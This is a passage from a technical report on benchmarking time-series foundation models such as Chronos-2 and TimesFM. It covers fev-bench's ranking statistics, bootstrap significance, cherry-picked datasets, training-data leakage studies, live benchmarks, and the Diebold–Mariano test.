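Shchur and colleagues reduce each column to two numbers. The win rate goes through every task and every rival, and counts how often the model has the lower loss:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of tasks × number of rivals)

The skill score compares the model with the seasonal naive forecast. If c₁ to c₁₀₀ are the ratios of the model's loss to the baseline's on the 100 tasks, then

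skill score = 1 − (c₁ × c₂ × … × c₁₀₀)^(1/100)

This is one minus the geometric mean that GIFT-Eval uses, except that fev-bench first clips the ratios to the range 0.01 to 100. One task at the upper limit therefore raises the average ratio by only 4.7%. But clipping also makes a very bad failure count the same as a far worse one.

The table shows some of the results, in percent, for the scaled quantile loss and for MASE, the measure for point forecasts. TFT is a neural network trained separately for each task, and CatBoost uses boosted decision trees.

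| Model | Win rate, quantiles | Skill, quantiles | Win rate, points | Skill, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4 | 47.3 | 87.2 | 35.5 |
| TiRex | 83.3 | 42.6 | 77.0 | 30.0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6 | 42.2 | 76.1 | 30.2 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 67.4 | 39.3 | 62.4 | 27.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 26.5 |
| TFT | 51.4 | 32.2 | 45.7 | 20.5 |
| CatBoost | 34.4 | 23.0 | 52.4 | 23.7 |
| AutoETS | 33.0 | −26.8 | 33.1 | 2.3 |
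| Seasonal naive | 19.6 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

The win rate doesn't measure how large the differences are. *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests a different way of generating forecasts with Chronos-2. The new method won 55% of tasks against the standard one, but its error was only about 0.2% lower. When scored on quantiles, AutoETS has a much higher win rate than the seasonal naive forecast, but its average loss is 27% higher because it does very badly on some tasks.

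The skill score measures the size of the gains but not how they are spread across tasks. A model has a skill score of 10% whether its loss is 10% lower than the baseline's on every task, or equal to the baseline's on 90 tasks and 65% lower on the other ten.

Win rate and skill score can therefore rank models differently. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (Saha and Shmakov, 2026) scored models on fev-bench with the weighted quantile loss. The largest version of Toto 2.0 had a slightly higher win rate than Chronos-2 (74.6% against 73.8%) but a lower skill score (49.2% against 51.5%). A likely reason is that Toto 2.0 cannot use covariates and so loses by a wide margin on tasks where they matter.

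Tasks with large losses dominate a plain average of the losses, so it can also disagree with the skill score. In *A Verifier from the Past* (2026), some methods of adjusting a model's forecasts raised its skill score on fev-bench but worsened the plain average.

### Quantiles or point forecasts

When their scores are converted into errors, CatBoost's quantile loss is about 14% higher than TFT's, while its point forecast error is about 4% lower.

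MASE scores only the median forecast, while the quantile loss also scores the spread. CatBoost improves on the seasonal naive forecast by 23% or 24% on both measures, but TFT's improvement rises from 20.5% on MASE to 32.2% on the quantile loss. TFT therefore forecasts the spread better than CatBoost, though its medians are less accurate.

CatBoost is a better choice than TFT for a user who only needs the median, but TFT is better for one who needs to set safety stock or a risk limit. The measure has to be chosen to suit the decision, before anyone sees the results, because a developer with both tables can always quote the more flattering one.

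### Average ranks and Bradley–Terry ratings

Many benchmarks report average ranks, and some report Bradley–Terry ratings, which work like chess Elo ratings. Shchur and colleagues prove that both put models in the same order as the win rate if every model runs on every task.

For ranks, the proof is a matter of counting. A model that ranks third on a task has lost to two rivals and beaten the rest. With M models, this gives

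win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

Chronos-2's win rate of 91.4% among 21 models is therefore the same result as an average rank of 2.7.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each forecasting model a rating r and assumes that

chance that j beats k = 1 / (1 + e^−(rⱼ − rₖ))

Fitting the ratings by maximum likelihood makes each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If j has a higher rating than k, the formula gives j a better chance than k against each of the other models, and a better than even chance against k itself. This makes j's expected number of wins higher than k's, so j's actual number is higher too.

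The proof fails if models are compared against different sets of models. A model compared only with weak ones can have a high win rate, and the ratings correct for this. On a benchmark where every model runs on every task, no correction is needed, so all three numbers on a leaderboard give the same ranking.

All three also change when a new model enters, because some models beat it more often than others do. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's win rate fell from 91.4% in the original comparison to 81.2% in September 2026, as reported in *t0*. Its skill was 47.3% both times. Win rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same set of models.

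### Resampling the tasks

To find out which differences would survive a different choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues use a paired bootstrap.

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, with replacement. Some tasks appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Compute the win rate and the skill score of one model directly against another on these tasks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

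A model's lead over another is statistically significant if the interval for its win rate excludes 50% or the interval for its skill score excludes zero. By this test, Chronos-2 had a significant lead over every other model. Neither TiRex nor TimesFM-2.5 had a significant lead over the other, and either could have come second with different tasks. Their average losses differ by only 0.7%.

One hundred tasks give fairly wide intervals. A model has to win about 61 of them for the interval to exclude 50%, so the new decoding method's 55% win rate could easily be due to chance. The width of the interval for skill depends on how much the gap between the two models varies across tasks. If the ratio of their losses typically varies by about 20% from task to task, an average gap of less than about 4% is not significant.

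The same method casts doubt on parts of GIFT-Eval's ranking. In *t0*, t0-alpha had a lower loss than Chronos-2 on 43% of the 97 tasks, with an interval from 33% to 54%. Of the five higher-ranked models in that comparison, only Toto 2.0 was clearly better than t0-alpha.

Pairing matters because some tasks are hard for every model. Suppose model A's loss is 5% lower than B's on every task, while both models' loss ratios to the baseline range from 0.2 to 1 across tasks. Each model's own skill score then has a wide interval, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. But A's skill against B is 5% in every resample. For this reason Shchur and colleagues give intervals only for pairs. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) shows error bars around each model's own score, which a reader could easily mistake for a test of the differences. It also reports a paired Wilcoxon test, in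 which the Chronos-2 model beat every baseline with p below 10⁻⁶.

Their paper adds a third measure, improvability, the average gap between a model and the best model on each task. Chronos-2 had an improvability of 3.6% on quantiles, compared with 10.4% for the runner-up, so even where Chronos-2 lost, it was usually close to the winner. Like the win rate, improvability depends on which other models are in the table.

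### Shared dates and similar tasks

The bootstrap estimates only how the comparison would change with other tasks of the same kind. Every resample reuses the same losses from the same dates. Luck that affects a single task widens the interval because it adds to the variation between tasks, but luck that affects many tasks at once does not. For example, six tasks use British COVID-19 data from roughly the same two years, so a model that happened to suit that period would gain on all six.

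*TS-Arena* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes a live platform that tests models on new dates by having developers register forecasts before the outcomes exist. Shchur and colleagues object that developers would have to wait months for results, and see such platforms as a complement to fixed benchmarks.

The bootstrap also treats the 100 tasks as independent, although many are similar. Fifteen use server-monitoring data from a single collection. Measurements from the same two electricity transformers appear at four frequencies and are counted four times among the 96 datasets. In total, the 100 tasks come from about 40 sources. If the differences between two models had a correlation of 0.5 among tasks from the same source and none across sources, the 100 tasks would provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. The intervals should then be about 1.7 times as wide.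 Chronos-2's lead in the original comparison would still be clear with intervals that wide, but many smaller leads would not. An analyst can account for this by resampling whole sources instead of single tasks.

Shchur and colleagues checked whether the largest groups determine the ranking by giving each domain, and then each frequency, the same total weight. The order hardly changed, though an ensemble of statistical methods overtook TFT by win rate when each frequency had equal weight. This is reassuring about the order, but it doesn't widen the intervals.

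### Choosing datasets to suit a model

A confidence interval from resampling also doesn't protect against a benchmark whose tasks someone chose with the results in mind. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much such a choice can improve a model's rank. They ranked 13 models, seven classical methods and six neural networks, by a percentage error on 13 common datasets, then looked for the subset of datasets on which each model ranked highest.

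| Datasets chosen | Models that can be made to rank first | Models that can be made to rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

With four datasets, six of the 13 models could have been presented as the best. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and a model needs to come first on only one of these selections. The papers that introduced several of these models used between three and six datasets. Informer, a neural network whose rank varied between first and thirteenth, could still come first on five well-chosen datasets.

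These figures are a worst case, because Roque and colleagues searched for the subset of datasets that made a model look best and did not measure how often researchers do this. Their results are still a reason to distrust any claim, based on four datasets, that one model beats others, since a reader can't tell whether the datasets were chosen to favor it.

Using a smaller set of tasks can change the ranking even when the set isn't chosen to favor any model. Shchur and colleagues also offer a 20-task version of fev-bench for quick tests, and say that its results align with the full benchmark's. Chronos-2 leads both, but TabPFN-TS, fourth by quantile skill on all 100 tasks, is second on the 20, and TiRex drops from second to fourth. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, studied how to choose small sets that preserve rankings. For time series classification, five datasets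 chosen to represent the variety of the full 112 gave a ranking that had a 0.95 correlation with the full ranking, but for recommender systems, their methods were hardly better than random choice.

The same suspicion applies to fev-bench, whose creators also built the winning model, Chronos-2. The benchmark includes many tasks with covariates, and Chronos-2 was one of the few models that could use them. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, using the covariates raised its skill from 40.9% to 47.0%, which is a real advantage for anyone who has such data. Chronos-2 didn't need them to lead, since TiRex's skill on the same tasks was 38.7%.

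### Failed and leaked tasks

The proof about ranks and the comparison of skill scores both need a loss for every model on every task, so when a model crashes or exceeds the six-hour limit on a task, fev-bench gives it the seasonal naive forecast's loss. This usually has little effect. For example, the statistical ensemble failed on four tasks, and excluding them would raise its skill score from 20.7% to 21.4%. But the rule helps models that are worse on average than the seasonal naive forecast. AutoETS failed on three tasks, and each failure counted as a better result than its average on the other 97.

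The handling of leaked tasks is more contentious. Developers must declare every task whose data their model was trained on at the same frequency. fev-bench then replaces the model's losses on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model that was the strongest univariate model without leakage when the benchmark came out.

Shchur and colleagues considered two alternatives to substitution. Dropping the tasks only for the affected model would mean scoring models on different sets of tasks, as happened in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub when teams skipped weeks. Dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission. Substitution keeps the table complete and gives developers a reason to avoid the test data, but doesn't penalize disclosure so heavily that nobody would disclose.

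One objection is that the final score no longer describes a single model. Moirai-2.0 declared leakage on 28 tasks, so more than a quarter of its result comes from Chronos-Bolt, and the two models' scores are nearly the same. *TS-ICL* (2026), a paper on another foundation model, excludes models whose training data overlaps substantially with the benchmark and advises caution even about one model with 10% of tasks leaked.

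The rule also moves every affected model's score towards that of Chronos-Bolt, which lowers the scores of better models and raises those of weaker ones. The developer of a weaker model would therefore benefit from declaring too many tasks. The penalty for good models grows as models improve. A model with a skill of 49% that had to declare ten typical tasks would now lose about 0.9 percentage points, more than the gap between some neighbouring models in the ranking. For t0-alpha, which declared eight tasks, *t0* gives a skill of 42.2% under the rule and 42.9% with the model's own forecasts. The higher figure is not necessarily fairer, because having seen the data may have helped the model.

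As a check, Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks declared as leaked for any other model. The order of the remaining models did not change, but TiRex's lead over TimesFM-2.5 shrank from 0.4 points of skill to 0.1. Substitution is a reasonable rule for a public leaderboard, and its effect is small for models with few leaked tasks. It also seems to encourage developers to avoid leakage, since the developers of t0-beta excluded every fev-bench dataset from its training data.

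### The ranking in late 2026

Chronos-2 no longer leads fev-bench. The table shows the highest skill scores among the public submissions that Liu and colleagues collected for their October 2026 paper, and two older models for comparison.

| Model | Skill, quantiles (%) | Skill, points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 49.0 | 37.8 |
| ChakraTS | 48.1 | 36.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Lingjiang2.0 | 47.0 | 35.4 |
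| t0-beta | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| TiRex-2 | 45.5 | 33.7 |
| Toto 2.0 (2.5B) | 44.4 | 32.5 |
| TiRex | 42.6 | 30.0 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 42.2 | 30.2 |

Liu and colleagues' coding agent, which adapts TimesFM 3.0 to each task, scored 51.2% on quantile forecasts and 40.6% on point forecasts, but it is not a zero-shot model. TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tabular data, ranked sixth of 29 methods even though it had no special training on time series, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

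TimesFM 3.0's average quantile loss is 3.2% lower than Chronos-2's, and Chronos-2's is 1.2% lower than t0-beta's. Gaps of this size could be significant if the better model wins by a similar margin on most tasks, but they could disappear in a resample if the margin varies widely. The skill scores alone don't show which is the case, so a developer who claims first place should publish the paired interval against the runner-up.

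## Rain gauges in the Chronos training data: when a model has already seen the test

fev-bench replaces a model's losses on tasks whose data were in its training set, because the model might otherwise do too well on them. With older methods, a rolling backtest prevents this problem. The analyst fits the model only to data from before each origin, so a forecast for March 2019 comes from a model with no information about that month.

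Developers train a time series foundation model once, often years after the dates in the backtest. If they train it in 2024 on archives that run to 2023, its parameters may already reflect what happened in March 2019. At each origin, the analyst can withhold later values from the model's input but can't remove them from its parameters. The same backtest can therefore be a fair test of ARIMA but not of Chronos, Amazon's family of foundation models, even if preprocessing leaks no later data.

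### Direct and indirect leakage

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this problem. Direct leakage means the training data include the test series, and indirect leakage means they include a closely related series that covers the same dates.

Direct leakage is hard to avoid because developers and benchmark designers use the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets behind 22 foundation models and found 401, of which only 6% had never been in any model's training data. Dataset names don't reliably show overlaps. One electricity dataset is called ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014, Electricity or ECL, depending on the collection. Another, Elecdemand, contains part of an Australian dataset, with every value divided by 1,000. Two collections cite the same source for their 2015 ride-hailing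 data, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips.

Aksu and colleagues measured the effect of direct leakage when they built GIFT-Eval. They retrained Moirai without the benchmark's data and compared it with the original, whose training data overlapped with nine of the benchmark's datasets. Meyer and colleagues calculated that the original's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. The advantage also grew with model size, from 4 points for the small version to 13 for the base version and 34 for the large one.

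These averages are rough. The two versions were trained on different corpora, so the leaked data may not explain the whole gap. Outcomes near zero can also distort percentage errors. Meyer and colleagues' table of individual results lists the same twelve values under two datasets, probably by mistake.

Indirect leakage can also have a large effect. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with a model trained only on data from other forms of transport, such as buses and trains. When all the training data stopped before the test period, the mean absolute error was 439. When the training data continued to the end of the test period, the error was 248, which is 43% lower.

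Nearly all the training series in that experiment were strongly correlated with the metro. Meyer and colleagues tested a case with a smaller share of correlated series. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX, and then forecast the American S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the index data ended in 2019, and in the other they ran through 2020. Up to 1 May, which includes the COVID-19 crash, the average error was 217 index points without the 2020 data and 190 with them. The version with the 2020 data did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May the two versions were equally accurate.

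All ten runs cover one crash in one index. The network may have learned from the 2020 data what a crash looks like in general, not just what happened on those dates. Either way, nobody could have trained that version in early 2020, so a backtest over the period exaggerates how well it would have done.

Meyer and colleagues also count it as indirect leakage if a model trains on daily totals and is then tested on the hourly values that make up those totals. fev-bench is more lenient, since developers have to declare a dataset only if they used it at the same frequency.

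### Gauges inside and outside the training data

To measure how much a released model gains from leakage, an analyst needs test data that were certainly in its training set and similar data that were not. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) uses US rainfall records for both. Amazon published the training files for Chronos, which include daily rainfall from one group of US gauges but not from other gauges in the same national network.

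They cut the records for 2010 to 2014 into windows of 576 days, with 512 days as the model's input and 64 days to forecast. They compared 299 windows from gauges in the training files with 300 windows from gauges outside them. To check which group a gauge belonged in, they matched every daily value against the files for the first group but relied on the files' list of datasets for the second. The typical outside gauge was 39 km from the nearest training gauge, close enough to record many of the same storms, so the comparison measures the benefit of direct leakage beyond that of any indirect leakage.

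Chronos divides the possible values into bins and gives each bin a probability. Yang and colleagues scored it by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct bin, summed over the forecast. This is the logarithmic score from the influenza contests with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

The 46-million-parameter version of Chronos had an average cross-entropy of 139.7 on the training gauges and 134.7 on the outside gauges. It did 5.0 worse on the training gauges, with a 95% interval from 5.7 better to 16.1 worse.

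The training gauges may simply have had rainfall that was harder to forecast. Yang and colleagues adjusted for this with a measure of difficulty that doesn't involve any model:

difficulty = (average rainfall over the 64 forecast days) / (average day-to-day change over the 512 input days)

They then fitted a regression across all the windows:

cross-entropy = a + b × (1 for a training gauge, 0 for an outside gauge) + c × difficulty + error

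The coefficient b is the difference between the two groups at equal difficulty. For this version of Chronos, it was 3.1, with an interval from −6.5 to 12.9. Within that interval, the largest advantage for the training gauges is 6.5, or 4.8% of the outside gauges' average. With an advantage of that size, Chronos would have given the actual values about 10% more probability on average.

The upper limit was between 4.8% and 5.2% for the four versions of Chronos, which range from 20 million to 709 million parameters. It rose to between 5.2% and 5.7% when Yang and colleagues resampled neighbouring gauges together to account for storms that affect more than one gauge. Three other definitions of difficulty gave lower limits.

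As a second check, they tested five models from the Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama families, whose published training lists don't include these gauges. All five also did worse on the gauges from the Chronos files, which suggests rainfall there was harder to forecast. Relative to these models, Chronos did 1.2% better on its training gauges, with an interval from 5.8% better to 3.3% worse.

The limit of about 5% is good evidence against a large advantage, but it makes the study look more precise than it is. The design had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the true advantage was at least 11.5%. The limit is lower than 11.5% because the observed difference happened to be in the opposite direction.

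Yang and colleagues also restrict the result to one model family and one kind of data. Nobody assigned the gauges to the training files at random, so some difference other than difficulty could be hiding an advantage. The comparison can't measure the benefit of general familiarity with American weather, because that familiarity would help with both groups of gauges. Yang and colleagues doubt that this benefit should count as leakage, since learning about a field is the purpose of pretraining.

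### Two measures that barely depended on the model

Yang and colleagues also calculated MASE and the weighted quantile loss, the usual measures for these models, but neither could have revealed much about leakage. About 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days. When the forecast is zero, the absolute error is the rainfall, so MASE equals the difficulty measure above, whichever model made the forecast. An all-zero forecast had an average MASE of 0.6398, and so did the 46-million-parameter Chronos. On at least 97% of windows, the smallest version of Chronos had exactly the same MASE as each larger one.

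The weighted quantile loss had a similar problem. If the forecast is zero at every level and the rainfall is y, the pinball loss at level q is q × y. The nine levels average 0.5, so the doubled losses average y, and after dividing by total rainfall, the all-zero forecast scores exactly 1. The four versions of Chronos had average scores between 0.987 and 0.999, while their cross-entropy fell by about 8% from the smallest to the largest.

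MASE was 5.2% higher on the training gauges than on the outside gauges. The difference came almost entirely from the rainfall, but an analyst who used only MASE could have concluded that training on a gauge makes forecasts worse.

The weighted quantile loss can still be useful for rainfall. If it rains on 27% of days and the amounts follow an exponential distribution, a forecaster who knows only this long-run distribution would score about 0.93. The score is below 1 because the correct quantiles at levels 0.8 and 0.9 are above zero. The scores close to 1 therefore suggest that Chronos's upper quantiles were too low. A better forecaster could have scored noticeably lower, even though the scores of the Chronos versions were too similar to separate them clearly.

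Yang and colleagues disclose that they chose cross-entropy as their main measure after seeing these results. They recommend quoting a measure only after checking that it changes when the model does. An easy way to check is to score an all-zero forecast and several models of different sizes on the same data.

### How many copies a model needs to see

One explanation for the small effect is that Chronos saw each record too rarely to memorise it. Yang and colleagues estimate from Amazon's published settings that each day of rainfall appeared about 1.2 times in its original form during training, and about six times blended with other series. Chronos had about a 1 in 551 chance of seeing any given 576-day window in exactly the form used in the test.

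To find out how much repetition a model needs, they took six released models and trained them further on a corpus with planted copies. It contained 8,000 ordinary rainfall windows and 180 test windows, which they planted in one of three forms:

- exact copies;
- near-duplicates, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the test window;
- blends of the test window with another window.

Each test window appeared 1 to 32 times in the corpus. Training made ten passes over the corpus, so the models processed each window 10 to 320 times.

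Further training on rainfall improves forecasts of all rainfall, so Yang and colleagues compared the planted windows with 400 control windows that were not in the corpus. They counted how many of the ten test windows in each group improved more than 95% of the controls. Four or more would do so by chance only about once in 1,000 tries. A second test compared average improvements. The table shows the smallest number of exposures at which either test detected an effect.

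| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | none | none |
| TimesFM 1.0 and 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not above |
| Moirai, small version | none | none | none |

The minimum in this experiment was ten exposures. In a second run with scores after every pass, the effect appeared after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos and after 9 in TimesFM 1.0. Neither model showed a detectable effect after one exposure, though ten windows are too few to rule out a small effect.

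These thresholds are probably lower than they would be in ordinary pretraining, because the planted copies made up 19% of the corpus and came last in training, so nothing later could overwrite them. The thresholds also depend on the model and how it is trained, and TimesFM learned from related series as well as from exact copies. A clean result for Chronos is therefore weak evidence that TimesFM is clean. Yang and colleagues also cite work on language models in which training on a single copy of a test set measurably lowered the loss on that set.

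Moirai's result seems to conflict with the GIFT-Eval experiment, in which the original Moirai benefited from leakage. Model size may explain part of the difference. The small version gained the least in the GIFT-Eval experiment, and it is the only version in the planted test because Yang and colleagues found no setting at which the large version trained stably.

The kind of leak may also matter. Yang and colleagues say the GIFT-Eval overlap is with the benchmark's training data, which are earlier parts of the same series, while Meyer and colleagues say it is with the test data. If Yang and colleagues are right, the original Moirai could have learned a series' regular patterns without memorising any test values. Learning those patterns would help more with traffic, which repeats from week to week, than with rainfall.

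### Comparing old data with new

Testing a model on data recorded after its release, as the Nordic electricity comparison in the next section does, prevents leakage because those data can't have been in its training set. But comparing the model's scores on old and new data doesn't reliably measure how much leakage helped, because one period may be harder to forecast than the other.

Yang and colleagues tested the outside gauges again, using data from June 2024 onwards. The 46-million-parameter Chronos had an average cross-entropy of 124.4, which is 7.6% lower than on 2010–2014 data from the same pool of gauges. Neither set was in the training files, so the newer rainfall was easier to forecast. If it had been harder by the same amount, a before-and-after comparison would have looked like clear evidence of leakage. Even without a forecasting model, one simple rainfall statistic separated the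 two periods slightly better than allowed by the limit Yang and colleagues had set in advance for a fair comparison.

A before-and-after comparison is more convincing if it includes models that had seen neither the older nor the newer data. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark TimesX to compare two language models and two foundation models on 120 weekly series of Google searches, before and after June 2024, when the language models' training data ended. The foundation models had seen neither period, according to the published descriptions of their training data.

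| Model | MASE before June 2024 | MASE after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (language model) | 0.514 | 0.594 | +16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language model) | 0.606 | 0.681 | +12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.563 | 0.573 | +2% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.691 | 0.696 | +1% |

If the later period had been much harder to forecast, the foundation models' errors should have risen too. Gemini's error was 9% lower than TimesFM's before the cutoff and 4% higher after it, so testing only on the older data would have led to choosing the wrong model.

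This is better evidence of leakage than a comparison without controls, but it assumes that difficulty affects all four models in the same way. In the rainfall study, TimesFM's loss followed the difficulty measure much more closely than the other models' losses did. Liu and colleagues also give no confidence intervals, and one news event can affect many search series at once. A language model's training data may also include text about the event behind a surge in searches, even if it doesn't include the search data. A list of the time series in the training set would not reveal that kind of leakage.

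### Declarations and audits

The easiest remedy is to ask developers what they trained on, as fev-bench and GIFT-Eval do, but this depends on developers knowing the answer. Meyer and colleagues found that TimesFM's developers appear to have trained it on an hourly traffic dataset that they also used to evaluate it. The developers of Sundial, another foundation model, said they had removed overlaps with GIFT-Eval but didn't list them. Publishing the training files, as Amazon did for Chronos, is much better because outsiders can then check individual values.

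Declarations are even less useful against indirect leakage, because a developer would have to identify every training series related to any test series over the same dates.

An audit tries to detect leakage from the model's behaviour. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, briefly train a model on the suspect dataset and measure how efficiently it adapts:

adaptation efficiency = (relative fall in loss) / (distance the model's parameters moved)

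If the model has already learned the dataset, its loss should fall quickly while its parameters change only a little. An easy dataset can have the same effect, so Li and colleagues compare the results with those of four reference models that were not pretrained on time series. They then use a logistic regression to estimate the probability of leakage, and set the threshold high enough that no clean dataset in the calibration set is flagged.

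They tested the audit on 137 datasets and six foundation models, using the developers' documentation to label each dataset as leaked or clean. The audit's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on leaked datasets and its accuracy on clean ones, was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods that used only the model's initial loss reached at most 53%. Some of the labels may be wrong, which would make the audit look less accurate than it is.

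Li and colleagues also applied the audit to 50 datasets from TIME, which they treat as clean because Qiao and colleagues assembled the benchmark after the release of the six models. The audit cleared 97% of the 300 combinations of model and dataset, so false alarms are rare, but an audit that cleared everything would have scored 100%. If it also cleared 97% of the clean datasets in the main test, a balanced accuracy of 60% means that it caught only about 23% of the leaked ones. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

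Yang and colleagues tried one part of this method, measuring how far the parameters move, on the 46-million-parameter Chronos. It easily detected planted copies: the parameters moved 62% less for windows the model had been trained on 320 times than for new ones. It did not distinguish the original training gauges from the outside gauges. Four tests based on the model's loss also did no better than chance on the original gauges.

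### Collecting forecasts before the outcome

Meyer and colleagues argue that developers should be free to train on any data, and that benchmark designers should be responsible for preventing leakage. Designers would have to test only on dates after the last training date of every model in the comparison. A live benchmark meets this condition by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did.

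*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of activity on the 400 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The series count events such as new issues and code changes, by hour, day, week and month. At each forecast date, the organisers run all the models on the data available by then. Once the outcomes are known, they score the forecasts and divide each score by the score of a forecast that is always zero.

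In the first results, up to 12 February 2026, foundation models took the top four places, with TimesFM-2.5 first. These results cover only about five forecast dates at each frequency. All eleven ranked models had a median CRPS above 1, which is worse than always forecasting zero, probably because many projects have hours or days without any activity. Garza and colleagues take the median score across each group of series, so when most of the series are zero, an all-zero forecast gets a perfect score and any forecast that allows for some activity gets a worse one. Although a live benchmark can prevent leakage, this one uses a measure that suits its data badly.

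*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more fields, with 17 datasets on subjects such as weather, river flow, bitcoin prices and Wikipedia traffic. It scores a model only on outcomes released after that model joined. It also records the date each past value refers to and when the value became public, and a model receives only values that were public at the forecast origin. This also prevents later corrections from leaking into the model's inputs, as can happen with epidemic data.

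Their first results, from mid-2026, appear to overturn the static rankings. Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 ranked first and second by CRPS, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 ranked lowest among the foundation models. Wen and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks miss some aspects of robustness, but the scores for individual datasets suggest a different explanation.

| Model | Bitcoin, average percentage error | Bitcoin, CRPS | River flow, average percentage error | River flow, CRPS |
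|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.9% | 0.008 |
| Toto-1.0 | 1.1% | 0.010 | 1.0% | 0.010 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.0% | 0.112 | 0.9% | 0.139 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.0% | 0.136 | 0.8% | 0.172 |

The four models' point forecasts were about equally accurate, but their CRPS values differ by a factor of ten or more. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 would need implausibly wide intervals to score so badly, and neither model has this problem on static benchmarks. TiRex and all four classical methods also have CRPS values of about 0.1 on these two datasets. It seems more likely that the software scaled the two groups' scores differently.

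Other results in the same paper also cast doubt on the reversal. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 ranked first and second by root mean squared error. In four weekly rankings by CRPS, the lead shifted among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. Until someone explains the difference in scale, the reversal is not good evidence that static benchmarks rank models wrongly.

Live benchmarks also cost more to run than static ones. Garza and colleagues run each foundation model themselves on a graphics processor and include only models with public weights. Wen and colleagues instead ask outside developers to keep their models running on their own servers, which shifts the continuing expense from the organisers to the developers. Data feeds also fail, and seven of the 17 in LiveHouse-TS had gaps, so its first results cover only ten.

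TimesX is a cheaper compromise. Liu and colleagues designed it so that software can regularly add new data and users can test each model only on dates after its training data end. Most of the work is finding and checking news reports to go with the numbers. Language models do this for about $0.70 per series per quarter of data, or about $133 for all 190 series. The test is still retrospective, so users have to trust the developer's stated training cutoff, which a live benchmark doesn't require.

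## Carbon intensity in nine Nordic zones: how many forecast dates a comparison needs

Testing a foundation model only on dates after its release prevents leakage from pretraining, but a new model has few such dates. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) compared models less than three weeks after the release of the newest one. The study covers carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, in the nine price zones of Norway and Sweden. Carbon intensity forecasts could help people move flexible electricity use, such as car charging, to cleaner hours.

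The foundation models were Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026. The baselines were SARIMA (a seasonal version of ARIMA) and a gradient-boosting model made of decision trees. At midnight UTC each day, every model forecast the next 96 hours from past carbon intensity alone. The main test has 361 forecast origins in 2025. Mistral does not disclose Timestral's training data, so leakage is possible in this test. A second test has 14 origins, from 16 to 29 October 2026.

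Nicolaysen preregistered the study, fixing the design, the analysis code and the rule for interpreting the results before running the foundation models. This prevents an analyst from choosing the measure, baseline or zones that favour a model after seeing the results. A log lists twelve deviations, and the four made after registration changed no analysis. A Bitcoin blockchain timestamp shows when the plan existed, but it can't prove that nobody had already run the models. The outcomes of both tests and the baselines' results for 2025 were already available at that time.

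### The Diebold–Mariano test, step by step

The study uses the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, which several earlier comparisons in this report also relied on.

1. For each origin t, average each model's percentage error over the 96 hours and nine zones. Subtract the baseline's average from the foundation model's to get the loss difference dₜ.
2. Take the mean of dₜ over all n origins. A negative mean favours the foundation model.
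3. Estimate the long-run variance, which allows for correlation between nearby origins:

   V = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃)

   Here γ₀ is the variance of dₜ, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error, √(V/n).
5. Multiply the result by the small-sample correction of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold:

   c = √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

With daily origins and four-day forecasts, h is 4. The reference distribution for the result is a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so with 14 origins, a value beyond ±2.16 is significant at the 5% level.

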